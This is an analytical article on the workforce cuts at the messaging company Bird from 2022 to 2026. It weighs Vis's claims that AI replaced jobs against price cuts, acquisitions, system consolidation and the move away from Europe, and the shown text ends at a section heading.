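# Bird's reduction from over 1,000 employees to 120, and the role of AI

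## The company and how it grew past 1,000 employees

In October 2026 Robert Vis, founder and chief executive of the business-messaging company Bird, said its workforce had fallen from over 1,000 people to 120 in three years, a drop of more than 88%. Vis said AI had reduced the need for specialists and made versatile employees more valuable, according to Hindustan Times' *Tech CEO cuts workforce from over 1,000 to 120 in 3 years* (2026).

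Vis started the company in Amsterdam in 2011, and it traded as MessageBird until 2024. It is not the electric-scooter operator Bird, which was also in the news in late 2026 for losing its workforce. *Bird set for global shutdown on 15 December* (Browning, 2026) reported that the scooter company's chief executive had told staff it would stop operating.

### What Bird sells

Businesses pay Bird to reach their customers by text, email, WhatsApp or phone call, so that they don't have to deal with each network themselves. Figaro Digital's *MessageBird*, a company profile from November 2022, mentions takeaway orders, returned parcels, customer service and login codes as typical uses.

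To text a login code to a customer who is signing in, an online shop's software sends Bird the phone number and the message through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of commands that lets one program use another. The shop's developers wrote that connection once, months or years earlier. Bird's software checks that the shop's account may send texts, picks a route to the telecom operator that serves the number, and passes on the text, which the operator delivers to the phone. The process takes seconds, and normally nobody at Bird is involved.

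A text can pass through several gateways, resellers and other middlemen before it reaches an operator, and each can add a charge or lose the message. Vis told the interviewer Davis Baer that his company avoided this by connecting to operators directly. By October 2017 it had partnerships with 220 operators, according to Fortune (2017).

Customers pay by use, as Fortune (2020) explained, and not through a flat subscription. The operator in turn charges Bird for delivery. Bird's margin on a text is the gap between those two prices, less the cost of running its own systems. The company's 2022 accounts give a sense of how thin that gap is. Revenue was €582 million, and €419 million of it went on service providers and cloud computing, the Dutch IT publication Computable reported. So out of every €100 that customers paid, about €72 went straight out again, leaving €28 for wages, offices and everything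 else. (That is an average over all of the company's products. A single text could earn more or less.)

In *The end of CPaaS*, Vis (2024) wrote that text messaging had become a commodity and that margins on it were heading to zero. CPaaS, short for "communications platform as a service", is the industry's name for this business. The post's summary on Bird's site compares a new rate of $0.02 per text with $0.057 or more at competitors. A company in that position has to sell something more profitable on top of the texts or reduce its other costs, which are mostly staff.

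This is also why Bird's income figures need some care. Bird reports its income from customers as net revenue, which means it has subtracted something, but companies differ in what they subtract. If Bird subtracts the fees it passes on to operators, its net revenue will be far smaller than the total its customers paid and not comparable with the €582 million of 2022.

People do the work needed before and after a message is sent. Engineers build the connection to each channel and keep it working when WhatsApp or an operator changes something. In an interview with Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator, Vis said that doing this work for customers was a large part of what the company sold. Staff also agree terms with operators, win customers, help them get started and answer them when codes stop arriving. When MessageBird announced a Dublin office in July 2019, with up to 50 jobs over two years,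 the first posts were in sales, customer success (helping existing customers get more out of the product) and support.

The company needs more of these people when it adds a product, a country or a kind of customer. More traffic alone does not require more of them, and on Black Friday 2022 the company handled 3.3 billion emails with a workforce in the hundreds. Headcount at a business like this therefore depends mostly on how many things its managers are trying to do at once, and they can cut headcount substantially by doing fewer things, with or without AI.

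In the login example, the shop's developers programmed the system in advance to send a code when someone signs in. An AI agent, by contrast, is an AI system that gets a goal and a set of tools from a person and then chooses its own next steps. movetheneedle.news' *Bird.com opens its communications network to AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a late spare part. The agent looks up the order, finds the delay and emails the customer. The next day it checks the order again and decides whether to send another email or pass the case to a person. Bird's products included none of this while the company was growing. It announced a platform for such agents in September 2026.

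### From ZayPay to SparkPost

Vis got into messaging because his previous company, ZayPay, had an unreliable text-message supplier. ZayPay let people in more than 50 countries pay for things through their mobile phone bills. It checked phone numbers by text, but its supplier, then the market leader, lost some texts and delivered others late, which Vis told Baer was costing ZayPay revenue. His team built its own messaging technology and connected it to a Dutch operator, something he said only big companies such as Nokia and Ericsson were doing at the time. By his account, the old supplier became their first client within weeks. Contrary Research dates the sale of ZayPay to November 2011. Vis kept the messaging business, which had been called Mobile Tulip and became MessageBird.

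For the next six years the company lived on its own income. Its first large outside investment came in October 2017, when the venture capital firms Accel and Atomico put in $60 million. Fortune described it then as profitable and on course for annual revenue of $100 million. (The Spanish government's start-up database, startups.one.gob.es, also lists a seed investment of $120,000, so the claim of six years without outside money may be very slightly rounded.)

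Vis told Baer in about 2018, when the company had nearly 200 employees, that it had grown by "staying as lean as possible for as long as possible", and he contrasted this with founders who scale up too fast. Four years later he apologised to staff for having scaled up too fast himself.

Investors added $40 million in early 2019. In October 2020 the company raised $200 million at a $3 billion valuation in a round led by the Silicon Valley firm Spark Capital, according to Loyens & Loeff, the law firm that advised on it. By then Vis was telling Fortune that he planned to be ready for a stock market listing by the following June. In April 2021 the company extended that round by $800 million, bringing the total to $1 billion. Kenyon, in *MessageBird raises $1B and acquires SparkPost*, breaks that total into $700 million of equity and $300 million of debt. VentureBeat put the new valuation at $3.8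 billion, including debt.

Bird spent much of this money on buying other companies. Silicon Canals lists the purchases of TelServ, which supplied phone numbers to businesses, in December 2019; the British software firm Pusher, for $35 million, in December 2020; and the video-meeting company 24sessions in March 2021. Computable gives the price of 24sessions as €24 million. The law firm Fenwick advised on the March 2021 purchase of Hull, an Atlanta company whose software gathers a business's customer data in one place.

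In April 2021 MessageBird agreed to a much larger acquisition, paying $600 million in cash for SparkPost, an American email company whose systems sent 4 to 5 trillion emails a year. The price was more than half of what MessageBird had raised in the round. The purchase gave it a second large product and a foothold in the United States. Its American rival Twilio, the company it most resembled, had already bought the email firm SendGrid for $2 billion.

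Revenue kept rising, from €366 million in 2020 to €434 million in 2021, according to the Spanish database. But the company lost €32 million in 2021. Vis later wrote that it had become profitable again late that year, which is compatible with a loss for the full year.

Claims about profit also depend on the measure used. Bird has more recently favoured EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation and amortisation are accounting charges that spread the cost of past purchases over several years. Depreciation covers things like servers, and amortisation covers things like acquired software and customer lists. Lenders and investors like EBITDA because it comes closer to what the business earns from day to day. But it also leaves out interest on debt and much of the cost of acquisitions, so a company that has borrowed to buy its competitors can report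 a healthy EBITDA and still lose money.

### When headcount peaked

Headcount, the number of people a company employs, usually excludes contractors and the staff of outside firms. That may matter here, because it is hard to find when MessageBird had 1,000 employees.

MessageBird had nearly 200 employees in 2018 and nearly 250 in July 2019. When it announced the SparkPost deal in April 2021, it said the combined company would have 700. Bloomberg Law's *MessageBird Raises $800 Million, Buys U.S. Startup SparkPost* (2021) quotes Vis as saying that the company had perhaps 20 people in the United States and would have about 300 once the deal closed. The purchase would therefore add roughly 280 people, or 40% of the combined workforce.

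Without them, about 420 employees remain, some 170 more than in July 2019. Those 170 include any employees who joined with TelServ, Pusher, 24sessions and Hull. Their number is unclear, so 40% is best treated as a minimum for the share that came through acquisitions.

The company kept hiring after April 2021 and planned to almost double its staff in Asia that year. In an undated recruitment profile, MessageBird reported having "over 850 Birds", its name for employees, which appears to be the highest figure published before 2026. The profile must date from between the SparkPost deal and the first layoffs in late 2022, since the workforce was too small before and after. The Figaro Digital profile from 28 November 2022 lists "800+".

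The layoff figures imply a workforce of roughly 775 to 805 just before the cuts began. Vis, in *CEO Robert Vis' email to Bird employees*, put the reduction at around 31% of the headcount in October 2022. DutchNews reported 240 job cuts in *Amsterdam tech firm Messagebird cuts workforce by 31%, or 240 jobs* (2022), while Computable reported about 250.

The figure of 1,000 comes from September 2026, when Bird said it had employed more than 1,000 people at its peak. Tech.eu's *Bird raises $450M in debt, headcount cut from 1,000 peak to 120* (2026) repeated it. Bird did not date the peak in either report. If the number is right, the peak most likely came in the first half of 2022 or a little before, and some 200 people had already left by October 2022, perhaps through attrition. Alternatively, Bird may have counted contractors and outsourced staff in 2026 but not in 2022, or someone may have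 rounded the number up. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct, so it is fair to say only that headcount peaked in 2021 or 2022 at somewhere between 850 and a little over 1,000.

For the size of the fall this hardly matters. From 850 to 120 is a drop of 86%, against 88% from 1,000.

The three-year period that Vis described, counted back from October 2026, began in October 2023. By then the company had been through the layoffs of late 2022, which left it with about 535 to 555 people, based on the numbers above. It is very hard to believe that it then almost doubled its workforce in ten months to reach over 1,000 by October 2023, straight after telling staff that it had grown too fast. The fall from the peak took at least four years, and the first few hundred people left before the three-year period began.

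## The cuts from late 2022 to February 2025

Bird, then called MessageBird, announced its first job cuts on 31 October 2022. Tech.eu's *MessageBird goes for a smaller nest, lets go of almost a third* (2022), dated 29 November, reports that Vis emailed employees that day to announce more. Vis wrote that the two rounds together would cut about 31% of the company's October workforce by the end of the year. Those losing their jobs would receive an email within 15 minutes at both their work and private addresses.

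### Late 2022: too many people, hired too fast

MessageBird did not say how many people it laid off, as Silicon Canals' *Amsterdam's MessageBird lays off 31% workforce amid 'uncertain economy'* noted, so the totals of 240 and about 250 are press figures. Vis didn't name the departments affected either, so the announcement doesn't show whether specialists were more likely to lose their jobs than other employees.

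Vis blamed the economy and himself. Inflation and interest rates were rising, investors had changed how they valued companies, and he was convinced that most of the world would be in recession in 2023. In 2021 investors were paying for profits that they expected young software companies to make many years later. When interest rates rise, those future profits are worth less today, because investors can earn a decent return on something safe instead. MessageBird probably could not have repeated its $1 billion funding round in late 2022, and without new funding it would have had to cover its costs from what it earned.

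He wrote that his own mistakes were that "we grew our headcount too fast" and that the company had been slow to integrate its acquisitions. SparkPost, for example, came with its own salespeople, support staff and finance department, and a buyer pays for both sets of staff until it merges them. At least 40% of the workforce in the spring of 2021 had come with acquired companies, so there may well have been enough duplication to account for much of the 31% cut.

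Vis wrote that the company was operating profitably and had passed $600 million in "run rate" revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. He presented the cuts as a return to how the company worked before it took outside money. Departing employees got at least three months' pay and a share of their annual bonus, and those in the country on work visas got individual help with them.

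Vis gave his reasons at some length without mentioning AI or any other kind of automation. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next day, 30 November 2022. Language models existed before then, but very few companies ran any part of their operations on them. So AI can't explain the largest of the three rounds up to February 2025.

Other technology companies were also cutting staff that month without AI. DutchNews mentioned cuts of 40 jobs at the Eindhoven software firm Sendcloud, a tenth of its staff, and 170 at the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. Twilio is a better comparison because it sold the same kind of service as MessageBird and had been through the same boom. It cut 11% of its staff in September 2022 and a further 17% in February 2023, the second time explicitly to lower costs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Twilio lets go 17% of employees in latest workforce reduction* (2023). Together,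 the two cuts removed about 26% of its staff in five months, not far short of MessageBird's 31%.

Vis promised the remaining staff that he would do his best to prevent further cuts. The company announced its next round a little over a year later.

### February 2024: a price cut and 90 sales jobs

On 1 February 2024 the company renamed itself Bird and cut its prices. In a post signed by Vis, Bird (2024) offered text messages at 90% off, so a customer spending $100,000 on texts with a company like Twilio would pay $10,000. It also offered email at 40% less than the marketing-software firms Klaviyo and Attentive charged. Vis wrote that Bird was "taking our margins to zero".

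The 90% discount can't have applied to all texts. Bird paid about 72% of its revenue to suppliers in 2022, so giving up its whole margin would have cut the average bill by only about 28%. The per-text rates on Bird's own site work out to at least 65% below competitors'. A 90% discount is possible only on routes where a competitor charges many times the operator's rate.

Bird wanted to use cheap messages to sell Bird CRM, which it launched on the same day. Customer relationship management (CRM) software is where a business keeps its customer records and runs its marketing, sales and support. Until then, customers had mostly bought separate connections to each channel and built on them themselves. Techzine's *MessageBird rebrands as Bird and lowers prices* described Bird's plan to merge these into one finished product. In *Dutch software firm MessageBird rebrands as Bird, slashes prices*, Sterling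 reported for Reuters that the aim was to win market share. A source also told Sterling that Bird was considering a stock market listing in 2024 or 2025, which would have given it another reason to cut costs.

Vis wrote in the post that "AI changed the game and flipped everything" and that the next ten years would be about what customers could do with a channel, no longer about access to it. He was arguing for changing the product, and did not say in the post that Bird needed fewer employees.

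Soon afterwards, Bird dismissed 90 people in seven minutes. They were well-paid salespeople, according to Techzine's *AI is often just a good excuse for layoffs*, and Vis had concluded that the company no longer needed them. With AI, the remaining 80% of the workforce were supposed to get as much done as before.

If 90 people were a fifth of the workforce, Bird had about 450 employees before the round and 360 after it. It had ended 2022 with roughly 535 to 555, so its headcount fell by about 85 to 105 during 2023 and January 2024 without any announced layoffs. The most likely explanation is that people resigned and Bird didn't replace them.

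#### Which software was supposed to do their work?

Techzine did not name any specific AI, and complained that executives seldom say what kind they mean. The closest thing to a description comes from the "AI employee", a product Bird was selling a year later. Bird's *What is an AI employee* defines it as a virtual agent, built on large language models, that answers customers and takes permitted actions. It uses documents the business has given it and stays within limits the business has set.

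Some sales work would suit such a system. If a hotel chain fills in a form on Bird's site to ask about WhatsApp messages, a junior salesperson would normally write back, ask how many messages the chain sends and to which countries, judge whether the account is worth a senior colleague's time, and enter it all in the CRM. A language model can ask the same questions, look up the prices and book a call with the senior colleague. It is much harder to imagine one negotiating a three-year contract with a bank, and the phrase "well-paid salespeople" suggests that at least some of the 90 did that sort of work.

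The dates don't support Bird's claim. In the February post, Vis called Bird CRM a first version with lots still to do. Mitchell (2024), in *Bird Unveils an AI-First CRM, Announces a 90 Percent Discount on Sinch*, reported that an "AI-first" version launched at the end of July, months after the salespeople had gone. Bird may have been using an early version internally, or another company's tools, but it had not yet released software that would have made the claim easy to believe.

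The price cut is at least as good an explanation. A company pays salespeople well because they bring in contracts with a healthy margin. If it sells texts close to cost, at a price published on its website, salespeople have much less to negotiate and the company has very little to pay commission from. Vis has not publicly given this reason, but it fits the timing and would explain why the cuts fell on sales.

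#### Techzine's objection

Techzine argued that companies were using AI as an excuse for ordinary cutbacks. Its main reason was that companies had barely had time to find out what the tools could do, let alone which employees they could replace. Language models had been in common use for only a year, and the big vendors' business platforms for only a few months.

Techzine also argued that AI creates work at first, so a company serious about it should have been hiring, at least for a while. Somebody has to decide what the tools may be used for, connect them to the company's data and keep improving them. In research by the software company Red Hat, 72% of IT managers said a lack of AI knowledge was a problem. Techzine suggested that the real motive was to please investors, who rewarded cost cuts. It quoted Fabian Stephany of the Oxford Internet Institute, who had called the fight against robots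 "a nice cover story" for outsourcing and plain cost-cutting.

Most of this is about the industry in general. Techzine had no evidence from inside Bird, such as who took over the 90 people's customers or how many enquiries software was answering. Answering routine enquiries was also one of the few things language models could already do reasonably well in early 2024, so the argument from timing is weaker for sales than for most other work. But Bird claimed that AI could replace these people, so it was up to Bird to show it. Techzine concluded that there was no evidence for the claim, and it printed no reply from Vis.

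### One system in place of 35

Bird was meanwhile replacing software it had bought from other companies. In its first shareholder letter, which covers 2024, Bird said it had moved from more than 35 separate systems, including Salesforce, Zendesk, Jira, Marketo, Brex and Bamboo, to its own platform, according to Silicon Canals. This change could eliminate many office jobs even without AI.

For example, when a restaurant chain becomes a customer, marketing already has its details in Marketo because the chain once signed up for a newsletter. The salesperson uses Salesforce, so someone has to keep the two lists consistent. When the chain's texts stop arriving, the complaint goes into Zendesk, where the support agent may not be able to see the contract. The engineer who has to fix the fault learns of it through Jira. At the end of the month, an analyst exports figures from several of these systems,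 finds different customer counts, and spends two days working out why.

These people's work is useful, but a good part of it exists only because the systems are separate. Each system also needs an administrator, a contract, security checks and training for new users. Moving everything into one database would eliminate much of that work. The jobs most at risk are those between departments, such as sales operations, systems administration and reporting.

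Bird's own examples require little AI. In the letter, Vis described how hiring someone automatically sets up their IT accounts and payroll, which takes a fixed rule of the kind programmers have written for decades. Bird also cut its banking relationships from 35 to 3, a change that involves no AI and leaves the finance department with far fewer accounts to reconcile.

Bird's platform included AI agents for customer support, screening job candidates and processing expenses, as part of Business in a Box, a package launched in December 2024. Merging systems makes such agents much more useful, because the order, the contract and the complaint are then all in one place. It also makes it hard to tell afterwards which change eliminated a given job. If a support team shrinks from ten people to four after a company merges its systems and adds an agent, an outsider can't tell how many of the six jobs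 were lost to the shared database and how many to the agent, and the company may not be able to either.

A company also has to build and maintain the replacement. For most companies, this would cost as much as it saved, because 35 established products contain an enormous amount of work. Bird was unusual because it was developing the same platform to sell, so its own staff could use it at little extra cost.

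The plan seems to be older than ChatGPT. Mitchell reported that in July 2024 Vis described the new platform as the result of three and a half years of strategising, which puts the start around the beginning of 2021. Bird was still buying companies and hiring quickly then, so the plan did not yet include a smaller workforce.

### The 2024 results

Bird reported 2024 revenue of €207.4 million and EBITDA of €83.4 million in its shareholder letter, according to Silicon Canals. Revenue was 101.3% of the target and EBITDA was 226.6%. Operating expenses fell by 17%, and Bird said it had no debt.

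Sterling, citing the company's filing with the Dutch Chamber of Commerce, gave sales of €555 million and a net profit of €17 million for 2023. The apparent collapse in revenue after that isn't a like-for-like comparison, because Bird almost certainly left operator fees out of its 2024 figure. It also reported a gross margin of 83%, meaning that only 17% of revenue went on the direct costs of the service, compared with 72% in 2022. Price cuts can't explain that change, since they push the gross margin down.

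EBITDA is the better guide because it is calculated after operator fees either way. A source told Sterling that it was around €80 million in 2023. If that is right, the 2024 result of €83.4 million was only about 4% higher. That result was 226.6% of target, so Bird had planned for about €37 million, less than half of what it had reportedly made the year before. It apparently expected the price cut to reduce earnings sharply.

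Operating expenses fell by 17% while EBITDA hardly moved, so gross profit must have shrunk, assuming the source was right about 2023. Lower message prices would explain this. If they were the cause, most of the savings from the smaller payroll and the cancelled software contracts went to offset them.

However, Bird did not take its margins to zero. By the end of the year, Bird CRM had reached €17 million in annual recurring revenue, the amount its subscriptions would bring in over twelve months. That is equivalent to about 8% of the company's revenue. Messaging and email must have brought in most of the rest, and with a 40% EBITDA margin, the company was still making a profit on them.

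One of Techzine's warnings was that companies didn't yet know whether the people they called redundant really were. Bird got through most of a year without its 90 salespeople and beat its targets, so it could manage without them. That doesn't show whether AI was doing their work, because the results would look the same if the price cut had left the salespeople with too little to do.

Vis published the letter with a LinkedIn post about three years of "excruciating pain", in which he wrote of "decreasing headcount by 70%" while speeding up innovation tenfold. He gave no measure for the tenfold claim. A 70% cut from the about 800 employees of October 2022 leaves about 240, which is also how many remained after the February 2025 round. The same cut from a peak of 1,000 would leave 300, which fits the published rounds less well.

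The same post mentions executives who "repeatedly leave". Such departures are never counted in an announced round of cuts, but they reduce headcount if nobody replaces the person who left.

### February 2025: 120 jobs and several reasons

On a Friday in February 2025, Bird told 120 employees that it was cutting their jobs. This was roughly a third of the workforce, and most of the jobs were in Europe, according to TechCrunch's *Bird cuts 120 jobs as part of 'strategic realignment'*. Bird had about 360 employees after the dismissals of early 2024, so headcount had barely changed over the following year, and the new cuts left about 240.

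Vis told TechCrunch that Bird's customers were increasingly in the Americas and Asia, and that he wanted his teams closer to them, in the same time zones and cultures. He said the adoption of AI had also contributed to the reduction in roles, and that the changes would help Bird return to the "agile, focused model" of its early years. He said the company's finances were strong and the changes were therefore "not a cost-reduction exercise".

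Two of these reasons could be true without Bird getting smaller, since a company that wants to be closer to its customers can close a job in Amsterdam and open one in New York or Singapore. If that had been the main reason, headcount should have recovered as Bird hired abroad. Tech.eu reported that it was down to 120 by September 2026, so any hiring in the Americas and Asia fell far short of replacing the people Bird had let go.

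The denial about costs is hard to reconcile with the salaries involved. Vis told the newspaper Het Parool that Bird paid its staff between €90,000 and €120,000 a year, and DutchNews' *Bird is leaving the Netherlands, blaming "bad climate for tech"* (2025) repeated the range. If the 120 were typical, their salaries came to between €10.8 million and €14.4 million a year, or 13% to 17% of the previous year's EBITDA. Vis may have meant only that Bird was not short of money, which its results support. But when software takes over a salaried job, the company stops paying the salary, which reduces its costs.

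Unlike the move towards customers, AI adoption implies fewer staff. It was also a more plausible reason than a year earlier, because Bird now had a relevant product. TNW's *Dutch unicorn Bird flees 'overregulated' Europe for 'global hubs'* (2025) described the "AI employee" as a chatbot that answered customers' questions, gave support and identified promising sales leads. But Vis said only that AI had contributed, and did not tell TechCrunch which of the 120 jobs it had affected, or how many.

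The talk of a focused model is similar to Vis's email of November 2022, which also promised a return to the company's roots. A company that tries to do fewer things needs fewer people, and Vis gave that explanation before he cited AI.

#### The argument about Europe

About two weeks later, Bird had another reason to cut jobs. Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, Vis announced on LinkedIn that the company would move most of its operations out of Europe. He told Sterling that Europe "lacks the environment we need to innovate in an AI-first era of technology". Bird would open three offices in the United States and one each in Singapore, Dubai and Istanbul, as well as a meditation and health centre for employees in Thailand. It would keep an office in Lithuania and, for the time being, keep paying taxes in the Netherlands.

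He gave TNW a list of complaints: the AI Act (the EU's new law on artificial intelligence), financing, compensation, taxes and employment law. Those about pay and dismissal were the most concrete. He told Het Parool that competitors such as Salesforce and Google could give employees share options on favourable tax terms, which was barely possible in the Netherlands, so talented people didn't come. He also thought redundancy rules didn't suit an industry where high salaries partly compensate people for the risk of having to change jobs. These are reasons to hire elsewhere, so they can explain why the jobs cut were European, but not why Bird needed fewer people overall.

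Vis was much vaguer about AI regulation. heise's *Bird leaves EU* noted that he had not said which rules he meant and that it was unclear how the AI Act affected Bird's technology. The act was still being phased in. Vis predicted that European rules "will block true innovation", which could be a reason to move but is not evidence that the rules had already caused any job losses.

The cuts and the move may have been one plan from the start. IO+'s *Tech giant Bird leaves the Netherlands* (2025) reported that Bird had cut the 120 jobs in preparation for the reorganisation. If so, Vis was explaining the same decision both times, more diplomatically when he mentioned closeness to customers at the beginning of the month than when he criticised Europe at the end of it.

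Vis also told Het Parool that people in American technology companies work 10 to 12 hours a day, seven days a week, and are rewarded for it, but that this goes against European working culture. A company can do the same amount of work with fewer employees if those who remain work much longer hours. Vis did not say that this was his plan for Bird, but his comparison clearly favoured America.

Reports differ on how many people the move affected. DutchNews said that the Amsterdam workforce had peaked at 600 and that about 40 jobs would stay there. IO+ wrote that Amsterdam had had about 600 employees until recently and now had 240, who would move to seven other offices around the world. Amsterdam can't have had 600 employees recently, because the whole company had only about 360 before the February round. The 240 is probably the whole company's remaining headcount, which IO+ seems to have mistaken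 for Amsterdam's.

Even so, many of those 240 must have been living in or near Amsterdam, and most of them would not have been among the 40 who could stay. Most would not have been able to work from home instead, since heise reported that Vis was largely ending that at the new offices. They could move to another country or look for another job. Bird would not have had to announce a round of cuts for those who quit.

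## Higher profit, the move to the United States and new debt, March 2025 to September 2026

After the February 2025 cuts, Bird had about 240 employees, a third fewer than a year earlier, and was moving most of its operations out of Amsterdam. It still made far more money in 2025 than in 2024. In its shareholder letter for the year, Bird reported net revenue of $244 million, cash EBITDA of $157 million and free cash flow of $149 million (Wilkinson, 2026, *Bird’s Earnings Signal a New CX Reality*). Free cash flow is the money left after a company pays for its running costs, taxes and investments.

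### Where the extra profit came from

Vis wrote that Bird was "increasing profitability by 100%". Checking this requires the 2024 results in dollars too. Silicon Canals' *Amsterdam’s Bird is now debt-free; achieves €207.4M revenue* reports EBITDA of €83.4 million for that year. At the average 2024 exchange rate of about $1.08 to the euro, revenue was $224 million and EBITDA was $90 million.

According to movetheneedle.news, Bird put its 2025 EBITDA at $165 million in September 2026, $8 million more than the figure in the letter. The letter gave cash EBITDA, which may explain the gap. Cash EBITDA has no standard definition, but companies often use it to subtract spending that plain EBITDA leaves out. For example, if a company pays engineers $8 million to build a new product, accounting rules may let it treat the money as an investment and spread the cost over several years as amortisation.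 The $8 million would then reduce cash EBITDA but not plain EBITDA. This would fit Bird, which was rebuilding much of its product in 2025. Alternatively, Bird may have revised the number when it finished its accounts, or added back one-off costs such as severance pay, as companies often do when they talk to lenders.

The table compares 2024 with both versions of 2025. "Costs" are everything between net revenue and EBITDA.

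| | 2024 | 2025, using $157m | 2025, using $165m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenue | $224m | $244m | $244m |
| Costs | $134m | $87m | $79m |
| EBITDA | $90m | $157m | $165m |
| EBITDA as a share of net revenue | 40% | 64% | 68% |
| Rise in EBITDA since 2024 | – | 74% | 83% |
| Share of that rise due to lower costs | – | 71% | 74% |

If the $165 million is plain EBITDA, that measure rose 83% and did not double. Vis may still be right that cash EBITDA doubled to $157 million. Bird's cash EBITDA would then have been $78.5 million in 2024, about $12 million less than its plain EBITDA for that year. A gap of that size is possible, since the two measures may have differed by $8 million in 2025.

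Revenue grew by about 9%, which added $20 million. Costs fell by $47 million to $55 million, so they account for nearly three-quarters of the improvement. (In euros, revenue grew by only about 4%, because the dollar weakened in 2025, and the share due to costs is higher still. Dollars are the fairer choice for a company with mostly American customers.)

This split assumes that "net revenue" in 2025 means the same as "revenue" in the 2024 letter. Bird had not subtracted some direct costs of the service, about 17% of revenue, from the 2024 figure. If it did subtract them in 2025, the comparable revenue for 2024 is about $186 million. Revenue would then have grown by 31%, and costs would have fallen by $9 million, using the lower profit figure.

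That is possible but less likely. At the salaries Vis has mentioned, cutting 120 jobs in February 2025 should have saved $10 million to $14 million over the rest of the year, before severance pay. Costs would then have fallen by less than that one round of cuts saved, so Bird would have had to spend more on something else.

On the likelier reading, the February round explains less than a third of the fall in costs. People who left later and were not replaced would explain some more. The rest must have come from non-salary costs such as software contracts, cloud computing, offices and supplier fees. Bird had told shareholders a year earlier that it had replaced more than 35 outside systems, so the 35 replacements in the 2025 letter were not new. But companies often pay for business software a year at a time, so some of the savings would have appeared only when the old contracts ran out.

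In a statement on pricing on 2 December 2025, Bird said it had used AI "to dramatically lower our operational costs" and was passing the savings directly to customers. Customers may have received some of the savings through lower prices, but Bird's EBITDA rose by at least $67 million that year, so the company kept a large part of them. Bird also repeated in the statement that margins on messaging infrastructure were moving towards zero, but it was keeping at least 64 cents of every dollar of net revenue as EBITDA.

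### What Bird says about its AI agents

Bird also told shareholders that it already had AI agents in production, meaning in everyday use. Wilkinson reported that these agents could take actions across Bird's platform, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The letter for 2024 had at least named some tasks, including customer support and expenses, but those tasks were for agents that Bird was selling.

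Such an agent could, for example, save work on expenses. An employee photographs a hotel receipt. The agent reads the amount and date, finds the trip in the calendar, checks the price against the company's limit and approves the payment. If the receipt is for two rooms, it asks the employee why. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, it passes the claim to the finance department, which then handles only the unusual cases. But at a company with 240 employees, processing expenses is perhaps one person's job, so this agent can't have saved much work.

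Customer support would matter more, because Bird says it has about 50,000 customers. It would be useful to know how many support requests the agents resolve without help, how often they make mistakes, and how many people did that work before, but Bird's public account of the results doesn't include these numbers. Bird also published a long review of 2025 that covers its products and message volumes but doesn't mention internal agents, costs or staff numbers.

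The review shows that Bird could handle more traffic with fewer people. It processed 19.9 billion emails over the Black Friday weekend of 2025, or about 5 billion a day if the weekend ran from Friday to Monday. On Black Friday 2022, it processed 3.3 billion with roughly three times as many employees. Bird reported no incidents that affected customers in 2025, so the cuts had not visibly damaged the service. However, this is little evidence about the effect of AI agents, because ordinary software was already sending the emails in 2022.

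Wilkinson cited the results as support for merging systems before adding agents. Bird's profit is weak evidence for that, because the company also cut a third of its jobs and moved offices that year.

### The bid for CM.com

In November 2025 Bird tried to buy CM.com, a competing Dutch messaging company listed on the Amsterdam stock exchange. Bird had already bought about 5% of its shares. Bird (2025) proposed paying €5.16 a share in cash, 20% above the previous day's closing price, or €165.8 million for the whole company. Bird's free cash flow for the year was about €132 million, enough to cover most of the price.

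CM.com refused two days later. Its boards wrote in *CM.com rejects unsolicited approach by Bird* that the price was too low and that the proposal offered no material long-term value to clients, employees or shareholders. In its reply of 7 November 2025, Bird defended the price as 11 to 12 times CM.com's EBITDA, when similar companies were trading at 9 to 11 times theirs. CM.com then sold about a million new shares to a single investor at €4.90 each, less than Bird was offering. Vis complained publicly about the sale, but he had promised CM.com's founders not to attempt a hostile takeover. Bird withdrew on 30 November and sold all its shares the next day.

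Vis argued that the companies suited each other because Bird served very large American businesses and CM.com served medium-sized ones in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. "This isn't about cost-cutting," he wrote in Bird's statement of 12 November 2025. But Bird's original announcement had listed operational efficiencies among the benefits. CM.com would have brought its own support staff and finance department, as SparkPost had, and Bird could have cut the duplicated jobs. Wilkinson thought Bird's strategy was to buy competitors and move their customers to its own platform, which would widen its margins.

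Bird had only 120 employees in September 2026 partly because CM.com's boards rejected its bid. If the bid had succeeded, CM.com's employees would have joined Bird's. Even if Bird had then let many of them go, it would probably have had far more than 120 people, with the same AI.

The attempted purchase also makes it less clear that Bird was leaving Europe. Less than nine months after Vis said the company was mostly leaving, it tried to buy a Dutch company with mainly local customers, and Vis said he wanted to build "a European technology champion". When the plan failed, Bird announced on 30 November 2025 that the Netherlands would remain central to its plans and that it would grow independently there.

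### May 2026: another fifth of the workforce

By the time of the 2025 letter, Bird planned to have two headquarters, in Amsterdam and New York. Vis wrote of "our never ending concerns on Europe", and the company reported that 75% of its revenue came from businesses with headquarters in the United States. Uber is a customer, so by this measure a text from Uber to a passenger in Amsterdam would count as American revenue.

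Two months later, in May 2026, Bird announced that it was cutting about 20% of its staff, most of them in Europe. Brussels Signal's *Dutch unicorn Bird slashes European workforce as CEO decries burden* quotes from the note Vis sent to employees. According to the article, his main reason was that he wanted to be closer to American customers. Bird had built its engineering and operations around Amsterdam, and he no longer thought that made sense. The article's headline and opening emphasise European regulation instead.

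The second reason was the burden of operating in Europe. Vis wrote that building a global technology company from a European base had "gotten harder over the past decade" and that this was "part of the picture". He didn't go into detail, and the complaints about the AI Act and employment law in the Brussels Signal article date from his 2025 campaign. AI had also automated tasks that used to need dedicated staff, though the article doesn't specify which tasks. Brussels Signal presents this as something that added to the shift towards America, so AI was at most a supporting reason.

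Bird said it would keep hiring in the United States for engineering and "go-to-market" roles (mostly sales and marketing), both kinds of work that AI is supposed to be good at. But as in 2025, any American hiring fell far short of replacing the people who left.

The published figures also show that most of the people who left Bird between March 2025 and September 2026 left outside the announced round. Bird had about 240 employees at the beginning and 120 at the end. If it still had 240 in May 2026, the 20% cut removed 48 jobs, and another 72 people must have left over the summer. If the cut brought the number down to 120, Bird had 150 employees beforehand, so the cut removed 30 jobs and 90 people had already left.

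| | Staff before the May round | Jobs cut in the round | Other net departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other departures came after May | 240 | 48 | 72 |
| All other departures came before May | 150 | 30 | 90 |

So 60% to 75% of the reduction happened without a public announcement. These are net figures, so if Bird hired in America, more people left than they show. The second row is probably closer to what happened, because the move out of Amsterdam began in 2025. Someone who quits because they don't want to move to New York or Singapore isn't leaving because of AI, though AI may help the company do without a replacement.

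### September 2026: borrowing to pay shareholders

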